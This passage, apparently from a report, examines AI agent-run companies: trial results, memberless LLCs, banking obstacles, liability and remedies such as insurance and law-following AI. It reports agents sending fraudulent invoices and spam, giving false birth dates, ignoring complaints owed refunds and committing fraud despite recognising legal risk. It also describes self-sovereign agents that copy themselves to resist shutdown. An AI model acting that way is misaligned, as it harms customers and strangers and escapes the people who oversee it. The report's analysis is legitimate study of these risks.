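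Real firms would fall somewhere between these extremes, because their agents have different instructions and the same model can act differently from one run to the next. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) gives some reason to think that different instructions wouldn't help much. Agents traded books on behalf of Anthropic's employees, and the researchers repeated the trading dozens of times with other models and instructions. The model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. However, negotiating over books is very different from committing fraud, so the result may not apply to fraud.

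Using several models might not help much either. Quinn and G.R. Hawk ran on models from different developers, and both responded to a blocked email account by sending invoices. Two agents are too few to establish a pattern, and Bottleneck Labs ran each model only once, so nobody knows how often Qwen would do this again.

A shared fault is also easier to repair, because once the developer knows about it, one update can correct the behaviour of all 10,000 firms, which is impossible with 10,000 human directors. The damage therefore depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault. In this trial, nobody did until members of the public complained, and people who receive an odd invoice from an unfamiliar company may delete it instead of complaining.

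### Who gets hurt

The next table separates harm to real people from conduct researchers have seen only in simulations, and from harm nobody has yet documented at an agent-run company.

| Who is harmed | Documented | Simulated | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Promises the business couldn't yet keep | Ignored complaints, price-fixing | Pyramid schemes, leaked documents |
| Bystanders | Spam, invoices for work they never ordered | Dozens of emails to one public office | The same fraud by thousands of firms at once |
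| Suppliers | | Invented bids, unpaid goods | Unpaid bills when a firm fails |
| Staff | Missing ingredients, muddled management | | Unsafe work, unpaid wages |
| Owners | Trading losses, goods sold below cost | Bankruptcy | Legal claims over what the agent did |

The documented harm is mostly minor. Quinn's invoices brought in no money, and people can delete spam. The businesses were also tiny and had few customers to mistreat. A busier company might do more harm. In Andon Labs' simulation, Claude Opus 5 set a record profit while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic. Real customers could have left bad reviews or reversed their payments.

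Staff have suffered fairly little harm so far. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune that businesses run by agents were hiring people and passing government labour inspections. Petersson sells the technology, but an inspection is at least an outside check. That check also depends on having people to contact, since an inspector who found a problem at the San Francisco shop could call Andon Labs.

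## Whether a company can exist with no human owner or manager

A company with no human owner or manager would have nobody for an inspector to call. Whether one can exist depends first on legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. People and companies have it, but AI systems don't. *How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) explains that US law treats a robot as property, so anyone it injures has to sue somebody else.

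An AI agent without legal personality can still do business by controlling a company that has it. When Luna orders candles, the wholesaler contracts with the company behind the shop, so Luna's legal status makes no difference. Lawyers disagree about whether that company could continue to exist after losing its last human owner or manager.

### A company without members

An ordinary Delaware corporation must have at least one director, who must be human. A limited liability company (LLC) needs no board. Its owners are called members, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets most of its internal rules.

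Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed using this flexibility to give software a legal existence. Software could already hold bitcoins without a bank account, Bayern (2014) wrote in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, and an LLC with no members would be a useful legal form for it. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible*, sets out four steps:

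1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it runs on, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

If this works, an agent-run translation bureau with no human owner or manager could own its computers, sign a contract with a hospital and sue over an unpaid invoice. It would still have to obey the law, and a state could still dissolve it. It would also need a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit usually loses by default. Bayern suggests that the founder could hire the lawyer in advance.

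The first and third steps are routine. In the second, a court might find an agreement to follow software too vague to enforce, though Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements. Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Under a uniform act that several states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, and New York allows 180 days. Bayern (2019) reads these limits as defaults that the operating agreement can change. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for adding one.

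Only one state has to accept the method. US courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so a memberless LLC formed in a state that accepts the method could probably operate in the others.

### Would a court accept it?

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Scherer argues that an LLC can't continue to exist after losing its last member. According to Bayern's reply, Scherer relies mainly on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC. The statute also refers to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer takes as a sign that the legislators had human beings in mind.

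Bayern answers that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute lets an LLC continue for a time without members. The pronouns are weak evidence, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. Even after an LLC is dissolved, it can own property and go to court while somebody winds up its affairs, which may take years.

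Scherer also thinks the result is too absurd for courts to tolerate. Bayern asks what a court would do instead, and gives the example of a robot's LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that the company has no human owner or manager. If the court reversed the sale and returned the price, the seller would gain $40,000 for no good reason. The neighbours would also struggle to show that anyone had wronged them.

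Bayern's reading of the wording is persuasive, but a judge might also ask why the statutes let a company go without members for a time. One reason is that lawyers like to set up "shelf" companies before they have a buyer, and Bayern concedes that these differ from a company that software runs permanently. A judge could reasonably decide that the statutes allow this to give people time to find a new member. In 2019 both writers were predicting how courts would treat a case that hadn't arisen.

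Bayern also describes arrangements that avoid the argument about the fourth step. In one, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, as Scherer requires, but no human owns either one, directly or indirectly.

In another scenario, an LLC has 1,000 members who barely know one another, and 990 of them must agree before anyone can overrule the software. Any 11 members could block a change, and Bayern imagines paying 20 of them in advance to vote no. People own this company, but none of them can direct it. A law that only required every LLC to have a human member wouldn't prevent this.

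### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepted Bayern's legal argument but was alarmed by it. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and calls legal entities with no human controllers "algorithmic entities". LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, because software cannot be imprisoned and does not fear punishment. The company would also give the software an identity, so people could trade with it without knowing it was software.

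LoPucki doubts that any one government could stop software from controlling companies. US states compete to register companies, and a company can easily move its registration elsewhere. A state that banned control by software would also need to find out which of its companies were controlled by software, and LoPucki argues that states often can't tell who controls a company.

The economic part of this warning was premature. LoPucki cited programs that could beat the best human players at chess and Go, and reported that most commentators thought software that good could run a profitable business. Far more capable models lost money on all 15 of their businesses in MMM-Bench. The prediction about crime is more plausible now that one of Bottleneck Labs' agents has billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered, though the billing didn't make money either.

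Bayern replies that existing LLCs already hide who owns expensive property, and that the law should deal with the harm a company does instead of banning one kind of internal structure. This is a fair answer to the charge of absurdity, but it doesn't help an official who can't find out who is responsible. The difficulty is the same whether the controller is a program or a money launderer, so rules that reveal human owners would also help expose companies that have none.

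The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report the people who ultimately owned or controlled them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. LoPucki's complaint therefore still applies to the LLCs that Bayern's method would use. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director and keeps a public register of the people with significant control over companies.

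### What legislatures have done

Several US states have changed their company law to accommodate businesses run by computer code, as Reyes (2021) notes in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*. Wyoming's law covers decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members typically make decisions through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed rules on a blockchain.

The 2021 text published by the Wyoming Legislature requires a DAO to have at least one member and lets software manage it only if somebody can update the software. The Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022) let members and software share the management to varying extents. The current rule, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes* (2026), gives management to the members, or to the members together with smart contracts. So software can do much of the managing in Wyoming,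 but it can't formally be the only manager.

Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a legal clinic that considered whether an AI could be the managing member of such a company. An obvious obstacle is that an AI isn't a legal person. But another company could presumably be the member, so requiring a member doesn't guarantee that there is a human.

Other states have tried to rule out legal personhood for AI. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* discusses laws against it in Idaho and Utah. Utah's bill barred state officials from granting an AI any form of legal personhood, according to *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further and bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors or managers.

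Laws like Utah's may not affect Bayern's method, because the LLC is the legal person and the software only makes the company's decisions. Ohio's ban on AI managers is more likely to apply, but a court would have to decide whether software counts as a manager when an operating agreement requires the company to follow its decisions.

Some opponents of AI personhood worry more about AI companies than about independent machines. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) warns that personhood could protect these companies from liability for harm their systems cause. An ownerless LLC might offer similar protection under existing law if its founder kept none of the responsibility.

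#### Delaware's proposal

Delaware is considering a new kind of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company, whose legally recognised managers could be AI agents. The journalist Holly Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced the draft bill in the state legislature by 19 November 2026. The company could sign contracts, own property and be sued during a state-supervised pilot, according to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026).

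*This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (Cawley, 2026) describes a proposal under which a company run by AI agents would still need one human. The proposal would give such companies a clear legal basis.

Nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, so a change there could have effects far beyond the state. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that in October, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan.

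Holly Quinn also reports that the draft would exempt many of the records these companies give to regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law. This may encourage companies to be frank with the state, but it would make the trial less useful to everyone else. Customers and other governments would want to know how often the agents broke rules.

#### Other countries

The Marshall Islands recognised DAOs in 2022, and parts of the European Union are studying how to classify digital entities. But none of these frameworks covers a company with no human members, according to the Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities*. The Institute writes for people who want to build such companies, so it had good reason to mention any framework that covered them. No government appears to have deliberately authorised an ownerless company, so anyone who wants one probably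 has to rely on general statutes, as Bayern does.

### Who opens the accounts

A company can exist in law and still be unable to trade. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) explains that banks ask for a passport or social security number, and card networks require a registered business with a tax number. An agent has none of these, so a person has to hold the account. Xu wants agents to use blockchain payments instead and so has a reason to emphasise these obstacles, but agents have run into several of them in real trials.

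| Requirement | Reported trial | Who met it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, card and payment accounts | MMM-Bench | The organisers supplied them |
| Web hosting | MMM-Bench | The organisers supplied it |
| App store permissions | GutCheck, the app Saul took over | Bottleneck Labs, before the trial |
| Proof of being human | GutCheck | A forum's founder posted one message; other sites kept Saul out |
| Acceptance of a website's terms | MMM-Bench | GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept them |
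| Date of birth | MMM-Bench | Gemini 4 Neon gave false ones; Claude Fable 5.2 refused |
| Lease and employment contracts | Andon Market | Andon Labs |

People met most of these requirements, usually before the agent started work. The trials therefore show that an agent can use a bank account, but not that it can get one. Every business in the trials had an owner, so they also can't show how a bank would treat a company with no owner.

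Unlike an agent on its own, a memberless LLC would have registration papers. But a US rule that took effect in 2018 required banks to identify at least one individual who controls a company before opening its account, and a memberless LLC would have nobody to name. Hiring a lawyer or an accountant wouldn't solve this, because someone who only carries out the software's instructions doesn't control the company.

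These checks cost very little when a company has an owner. Paying somebody $40 an hour for five hours to open accounts adds about three cents per job at a bureau that does 6,000 jobs a year. An ownerless company would have to find a person again whenever the bank wanted new documents or an advertising platform changed its terms. If it left even one of the bank's requests unanswered, the bank could close the account that receives all its income.

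An agent that could use only cryptocurrency would not need a bank, but it would be limited to suppliers and customers who accept cryptocurrency. All 12 sales in MMM-Bench came through Google Ads. A builder who wants a permit report expects to pay by card, and few people buy funeral programmes with cryptocurrency.

### An agent that outlives its operator

*Self-Sovereign Agent* considers an agent that pays for its own computing and keeps running after its operator loses interest or disappears. Under the paper's definition, the agent works without real-time human oversight and earns and spends enough money to keep itself running. It can also move or copy itself to other computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down, and change its methods when circumstances change.

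Agents could meet these conditions in stages. At the paper's first level, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing, and can stop the agent by withdrawing them. At the second level, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on a particular host or account. At the third, it can keep running after losing any one machine, and at the fourth it can also revise its own strategy and code.

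The agents in the trials described so far were all at the first level. They could work for hours or days without supervision, but their sponsors provided the money and could stop them, as Bottleneck Labs stopped its agent when strangers complained about the spam. Anthropic's shop adapted, but mainly because people gave its agent better tools and newer models.

The April 2026 paper cites a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index as evidence that agents struggle to do paid work. Fable 5.2 has since scored 41.3%, so this obstacle is shrinking quickly. However, the index supplies the projects, and an agent that has to support itself must also find clients.

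#### The break-even condition

An agent reaches the second level when

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud computing + transaction fees + failed attempts

all measured over the same period. This leaves out advertising, which was probably the largest cost in MMM-Bench apart from inference. An agent could satisfy the formula on every job and still go broke looking for the next customer.

The 15 businesses in MMM-Bench took in $826 and spent about $3,568, not counting inference, so revenue covered about 23% of that spending. If inference cost $6,000, as roughly estimated earlier, revenue covered only about 9% of the total.

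A company with an owner can survive losses for a while. Andon Market has lost money for months and stays open because Andon Labs pays the rent. A company without an owner has nobody to put in more money, and few lenders would want a borrower with no profits and no person to contact.

Fable's businesses each started with $1,000 and lost an average of $203 in 77 hours. At that rate, the money would last about 16 days. If each business also had to pay for inference, which averaged $400 per 72 hours for Bottleneck Labs' agents, the money would last about five days. The model's provider would then cut off access and the agent would stop, perhaps halfway through an order. Its LLC might still exist on paper, but nothing would be left to make its decisions.

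#### Surviving without steady profits

*Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that an agent doesn't have to earn money continuously or in many fields, so it could do one narrow job and stay switched off most of the time. If hosting and registration cost $50 a month, $1,000 would keep an idle company going for 20 months. Rescheck Desk averaged $79 a sale, so one returning customer a month would cover the $50 if each report cost no more than $29 to produce.

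A company run by an agent needs no customers if it has enough savings. A founder could leave $1 million to a memberless LLC, much as people leave money to charitable foundations. Invested at 4%, it would bring in about $110 a day, more than the $72 that the Stockholm café's agent spent on tokens. The company could cover an operating loss of $110 a day indefinitely, as long as it could keep an investment account open.

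Some agents already hold money without selling a service. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. According to the paper, most projects of this kind depend on issuing "meme coins", cryptocurrencies that usually start as jokes, and are therefore vulnerable to changes in a platform's rules. Speculators might support such an agent for longer than customers would, but they can lose interest in a meme coin quickly.

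Few people would have a reason to give away an agent that made money. The paper predicts that early versions will share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their surplus. A developer who can withdraw the funds still has considerable control. The paper also predicts that some people will release independent agents as experiments, as Bitcoin's creator did with Bitcoin. Such a founder might not mind if the agent never made a profit.

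Most of these agents would run out of money and shut down, but the most harmful ones might not. The paper warns that an agent trying to maximise its revenue may find that illegal work pays better than legal work. It could then keep paying for its computing until somebody froze its money or shut down the computers it ran on.

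## Who pays when an agent-run company does harm

Most agent-run companies have an owner, but a customer they harm may still be unable to recover her money. Suppose an agent-run bookkeeping firm prepares a builder's tax return. Some of her records are missing, and the agent fills the gap by inventing $500,000 of payments to subcontractors, so she underpays her tax by $150,000. When the tax office finds out, it demands the $150,000 plus a 20% penalty of $30,000, and she pays accountants and lawyers another $20,000 to sort it out. She owed the tax anyway, so her loss is $50,000, excluding interest.

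The firm has $1,000 in the bank. Its owner, who has never read a tax return, paid a consultant to set up the agent. The agent runs on a platform that hosts agent-run companies, and the platform pays a developer for the model. The builder could try to claim from the firm, the owner, the consultant, the platform or the developer.

### The company

The client's easiest claim is against the firm. She paid it to prepare her tax return with reasonable care and it didn't, so it broke its contract and was probably negligent too. The firm can't shift liability to the agent, because the agent isn't a legal person.

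Air Canada tried something similar in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page that said the opposite, and Air Canada refused the refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money as a result. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to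 pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

Sookman (2024) calls the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Business Law Today points out that the ruling came from a tribunal, not a court. Air Canada didn't explain its argument or produce the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might do better. A bookkeeping firm's contract could, for example, limit its liability to its fee, though courts don't always enforce such terms.

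Moffatt's main advantage over the builder was a defendant with money. She could win a judgment for $50,000 and collect $1,000.

### The owner

A company's owner normally risks only the money he has put into it. To get more, the builder would have to persuade a court to make the owner pay the company's debts, which is called "piercing the corporate veil".

Courts usually won't make an owner pay what a company owes just because the company holds very little money. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone didn't let an injured pedestrian claim from the owner personally. Courts are more willing to hold an owner liable when he has mixed the company's money with his own or used the company to deceive people.

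The builder doesn't need to pierce the corporate veil if the owner himself was careless. She could argue that he let an agent file tax returns that nobody read, although agents are well known for inventing figures. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody is at fault when an agent makes the decision, because the owner decided to leave the agent unsupervised. Each published incident strengthens her argument, and after the false invoices in Bottleneck Labs' trial, an owner can hardly say that nobody could have foreseen trouble.

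She would still have a lot to prove. Courts are reluctant to make a defendant pay for the purely financial losses of someone he has never dealt with, and this owner has never heard of her. He could also reply that human bookkeepers make as many mistakes. If they do, leaving the agent unsupervised might have been reasonable. Even if it wasn't, she would have to show that supervision would have caught the invented payments, and an owner who read one return in twenty would probably have missed them. A shareholder with 1% of the firm and no say in how it worked probably owes her nothing.

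### The consultant, the platform and the developer

The consultant has a contract with the owner but not with the builder, so to claim against the builder she would have to show that he owed her a duty of care. She has a fair case if he switched off a safety check, but a poor one if he only typed "run a bookkeeping firm".

The platform probably has more money than the owner. The builder could argue that the platform is the real operator, especially if it supplies the agent, holds the accounts and takes a share of the revenue. A supplier can't always avoid a claim by blaming its customer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal court let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screened applicants for employers, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. That ruling concerned employment law and decided only that the claim could go ahead.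 The platform's terms of service probably make the owner responsible for whatever his agent does, but the builder never agreed to those terms.

Her bank is unlikely to reimburse her if the agent also loses money from her account. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

The builder could try suing the developer under product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. US courts have not settled when AI software counts as a product. Even if this software does, US product liability generally covers injuries and damaged property, and she has lost only money.

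#### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive removes some of these obstacles. Software is a product under the directive even when customers only use it online, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, according to the text from the Council of the EU (2024), so a developer can't avoid liability by arguing that nobody told the model to do it. If a defective model is part of another company's agent, the victim can claim from both companies. A business that puts its own brand on the agent counts as a manufacturer.

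None of this would help the builder recover her $50,000. ActuIA explains that the directive covers injuries, psychological harm and the destruction of non-professional data, such as family photographs on her laptop, but not lost money.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries as finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve more with draft laws and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's parliament had still not received a government bill by 4 December. Until a country passes its law, people there generally can't use the directive against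 a private company.

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December. But a substantial software update counts as a new product, so an older agent could be covered by the rules when it gets a new model.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove that somebody's fault caused harm through AI. It might have helped the builder more, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but the fines don't compensate victims.

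### Crimes that nobody intended

The state may also want to punish someone. In the United States, it is a crime to wilfully help prepare a tax return that you know is false. The owner didn't know this return existed. The agent wrote the false figures, but the law doesn't treat it as a person who can commit a crime. A company can commit one, but prosecutors usually prove its intent through an employee or manager, and this firm has neither. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that concepts such as intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI systems.

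An agent's records could show that it recognised a legal risk before doing harm. In Kolt's tests, models sometimes committed fraud after recognising such a risk, and a written note of that kind would be damning evidence against a human bookkeeper. A court might treat the agent's reasoning as the company's, as it would an employee's. It could then fine the company, but a company with only $1,000 could not pay a larger fine.

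The owner is safer from prosecution if he never reads the returns, although not reading them makes him look negligent. Courts limit this incentive to stay ignorant by treating people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it, but this may not cover an owner who was merely uninterested.

Directors' duties leave a similar gap. Directors must act in good faith and oversee the company, and a director who leaves everything to an agent may be breaching those duties. But directors generally owe them to the company and its shareholders, so the builder can't sue over a breach. In an LLC that must do whatever its software decides, there may be nobody who owes these duties.

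Many penalties don't depend on intent. The tax office can penalise a company for filing an incorrect return, and a regulator can often withdraw a licence without proving that anyone meant to cheat. Existing penalties are a poor fit for agent-run companies mainly in the case of serious crimes, for which the punishment is prison.

### Why the firm won't spend $100

Suppose the firm has a 2% chance each year of causing a $50,000 loss like the builder's. A program that compares each return with the client's bank records would cost $100 a year and cut that chance to 1%. This would reduce the expected harm from $1,000 to $500 a year, which is well worth $100 to society. But the firm has only $1,000 to lose, so its own expected loss would fall from $20 to $10, a saving much smaller than the program's cost.

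Economists call such a firm judgment-proof: too poor to pay the damages a court would award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that judgment-proof people and firms take too little care and engage in too many risky activities. If the bookkeeping firm makes a profit of $300 a year before claims, its owner will keep it open even though it does $1,000 of expected harm to its clients.

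The legal rule also affects how much care the firm takes. Under strict liability, the firm pays for every false return, however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless. If buying the program counts as reasonable care, a firm that buys it is therefore not liable under the negligence rule.

| What the firm can lose | Saving from the program, strict liability | Saving from the program, negligence |
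|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | $20 |
| $5,000 | $50 | $100 |
| $10,000 | $100 | $200 |
| $50,000 | $500 | $1,000 |

The $100 program pays for itself if the firm has at least $10,000 to lose under strict liability, or at least $5,000 under negligence. This fits Shavell's general result that a negligence rule gives firms a reason to take care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. A firm with only $1,000 to lose has no financial reason to spend $100 on the program under either rule.

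A successful firm can lose its future income as well as its bank balance. An owner who expects to make $3,000 a year for many years would buy the program to protect that income. The problem is worst at firms with poor prospects, which so far include most of the businesses agents have started.

#### A thousand small firms

An owner can also keep few assets in the firm. A thousand firms like this one would cause about 20 losses a year, totalling $1 million, and the victims could collect at most $20,000 between them. If one company with $1 million did the same work, it would have to pay for most of those losses, so it would be worthwhile for it to spend $100,000 on the program to save $500,000.

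Splitting a business into many small companies is an old tactic, as Carlton's taxis show, but running a thousand of them used to require many managers. If agents can run them, the main extra costs are registration fees and some tokens. The owner can take out the profits every month so that no company holds more than $1,000. Courts can sometimes reverse payments that leave a company unable to pay its debts, but few victims would pay a lawyer to pursue this.

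A human bookkeeper who ruined a client might also lose her reputation and her career, but an agent-run firm can close and the same agent can open another the next day under a new name.

### What each remedy would do

The next table applies several remedies to the bookkeeping firm, assuming strict liability unless otherwise noted. The yearly costs exclude insurers' expenses and profits.

| Remedy | Does anyone buy the program? | Most the builder can collect | Yearly cost per firm |
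|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | $1,000 | $0 |
| Responsible person with $100,000 in savings | Yes | $50,000 | $600, plus pay for their time |
| Compulsory insurance, if the insurer can check for the program | Yes | $50,000 | $600 |
| Compulsory insurance, if it can't | No | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| $5,000 bond | Only under a negligence rule | $6,000 | $250 to $350 |
| Registration | No | $1,000 | A small fee |
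| Liability for the platform | Yes | $50,000 | $600 |
| Agents built to obey the law | No | $1,000 | Mostly the developer's |

#### A responsible person

The law could require every agent-run firm to name a human who is personally liable for its work. US tax law already does part of this by requiring anyone paid to prepare a federal return to sign it and give an identification number. Garfield AI, the debt-recovery law firm, similarly needed its regulator's approval. A named person with $100,000 in savings would insist on the program, because it would cut their expected loss by $500. They could also lose a licence or go to prison, which matters even to people with no savings. Shavell notes that criminal penalties can work where damages don't, but are costly to impose.

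Supervising this firm for an hour a week at $40 an hour would cost $2,080 a year, twice the expected harm to its clients. Small firms would therefore look for someone to sign without supervising, and people with nothing to lose would charge the least. A regulator could limit how many firms one person may sign for, but it would still have to check whether that person was reading the returns.

#### Insurance and bonds

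Without the program, a fair premium for $50,000 of cover is $1,000 a year, which equals the firm's entire assets. The firm wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because 98% of the premium would pay for losses it wouldn't otherwise bear. If the law made insurance compulsory and the insurer charged firms with the program $500, the firm would spend $100 on the program to save $500 on its premium. Spread over 200 clients, the $600 for the program and premium adds $3 to the price of a return. A firm that makes only $300 a year would have to close, which is a good result if it does more harm than it earns.

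Compulsory insurance can make firms less careful if the insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones. An uninsured firm with $20,000 would buy the program, but it would have no reason to if an insurer paid for everything. Agent-run firms may be easier to insure than human-run ones in this respect, because an insurer can check whether a program ran but can't see how closely a bookkeeper reads a return.

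Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, is trying to sell roughly this. It plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor had just raised $10 million, enough to cover only 200 losses the size of the builder's, even if it spent the money on nothing else.

Most of the insurance market is moving the other way. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability policies and the professional policies that cover mistakes like the builder's false return. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, quotes the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally as saying that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and that many companies have lost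 cover without knowing. Kenneally's company sells evidence that would help insurers price AI risks, so she has an interest in the problem, but Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, also found insurers preparing to exclude AI risks.

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover. A human bookkeeper who used AI to tidy up a spreadsheet could argue that her own mistake caused the loss. An agent-run firm could not argue this because an agent does all its work, so a policy with a broad AI exclusion would be almost worthless to it. Cyber insurance might not cover the bookkeeping firm's loss either, since nobody hacked the firm. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers that have spent years defining a hack now face new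 questions about agents. If no insurer will sell suitable cover, making it compulsory would effectively ban these firms.

A bond is money the firm sets aside in advance for possible victims. A firm with $1,000 that posts a $5,000 bond has $6,000 at stake. Under a negligence rule, the program then saves the firm $120, just enough to make it worth buying, but under strict liability it saves only $60. If the money could otherwise earn 5%, the bond costs $250 a year. A $50,000 bond would protect the builder fully, but it would cost $2,500 a year, and the firm couldn't raise the money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can keep out poorer parties whose work is worthwhile. For example, a firm that could easily pay $600 a year for insurance might never have $50,000 for a bond.

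Governments could also compensate victims directly. The Product Liability Directive lets EU countries set up compensation schemes for people whose defendants are insolvent or no longer exist. A scheme that also covered financial losses would repay the builder, but it would give the firm no reason to buy the program unless careless firms had to contribute more.

#### Registration

A register that linked each agent to a company and its owner would cost little, but the firm would still have only $1,000 to lose, so it wouldn't buy the program. Registration mainly helps other remedies work. The builder could find the owner, an insurer could see that he had closed three similar firms, and a court could see that he owned a thousand such firms. *How to Count AIs* proposes the A-corp, which would serve a similar purpose.

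Dishonest owners won't register by choice, so a register needs someone to enforce it, such as banks that refuse accounts to unregistered firms. Even then, an owner could register one agent and secretly use another.

#### Platforms and developers

A platform that hosts a thousand of these firms and has to pay for their faults faces expected losses of $1 million a year. It would run the program for all of them, which would probably cost much less than $100 per firm because the platform has to write the program only once. At $100 per firm, the program and the remaining losses would cost $600 a year per firm, or $50 a month. That equals Polsia's monthly subscription, so a platform with similar prices might have to double its fee.

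Shavell argues that making parties other than the injurer liable reduces risk to the extent that they have money at stake and can control the injurer. A platform that hosts the agent may meet both conditions. The developer of the model usually has more money but less control, since it may not know that its model is preparing tax returns. If held liable, it might forbid such work, even for firms that check the returns carefully. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't monitor the firms that use it or charge them for the risk.

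Dividing responsibility between these companies is also difficult in practice. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses this problem and the gaps that remain after the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive.

#### Agents that obey the law

All these remedies rely on someone's fear of losing money or freedom. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes designing agents to obey human laws. Such an agent would refuse to file a return it knew to be false, even if its owner would profit.

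The proposal borrows from the law on human agents, such as employees. A bookkeeper whose boss tells her to falsify a return has her own duty to refuse, and can be punished if she doesn't. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the law of agency relies on this duty to stop employers from profiting by passing harm on to others. An employer who replaces the bookkeeper with an AI agent removes someone who might have refused.

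If half of the firm's false returns contained figures that the agent knew were invented, an agent that always obeyed the law would cut the chance of a loss from 2% to 1%. That is as good as the $100 program, and it would work even if the firm had little money. It would not prevent honest mistakes, and a client harmed by one could still collect only $1,000.

Such an agent is hard to build. Kolt found that telling models to obey the law reduced fraud, but an owner can easily delete that instruction, and can also retrain a downloadable model. Many tax deductions are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal, and an agent that refused them all would make its clients overpay and soon look for a less strict bookkeeper. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* adds that laws written for people may not cover actions that are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at the speed and scale of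 AI. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) support the technology but call it only "plausibly desirable" in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

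## What could follow if many firms ran without people

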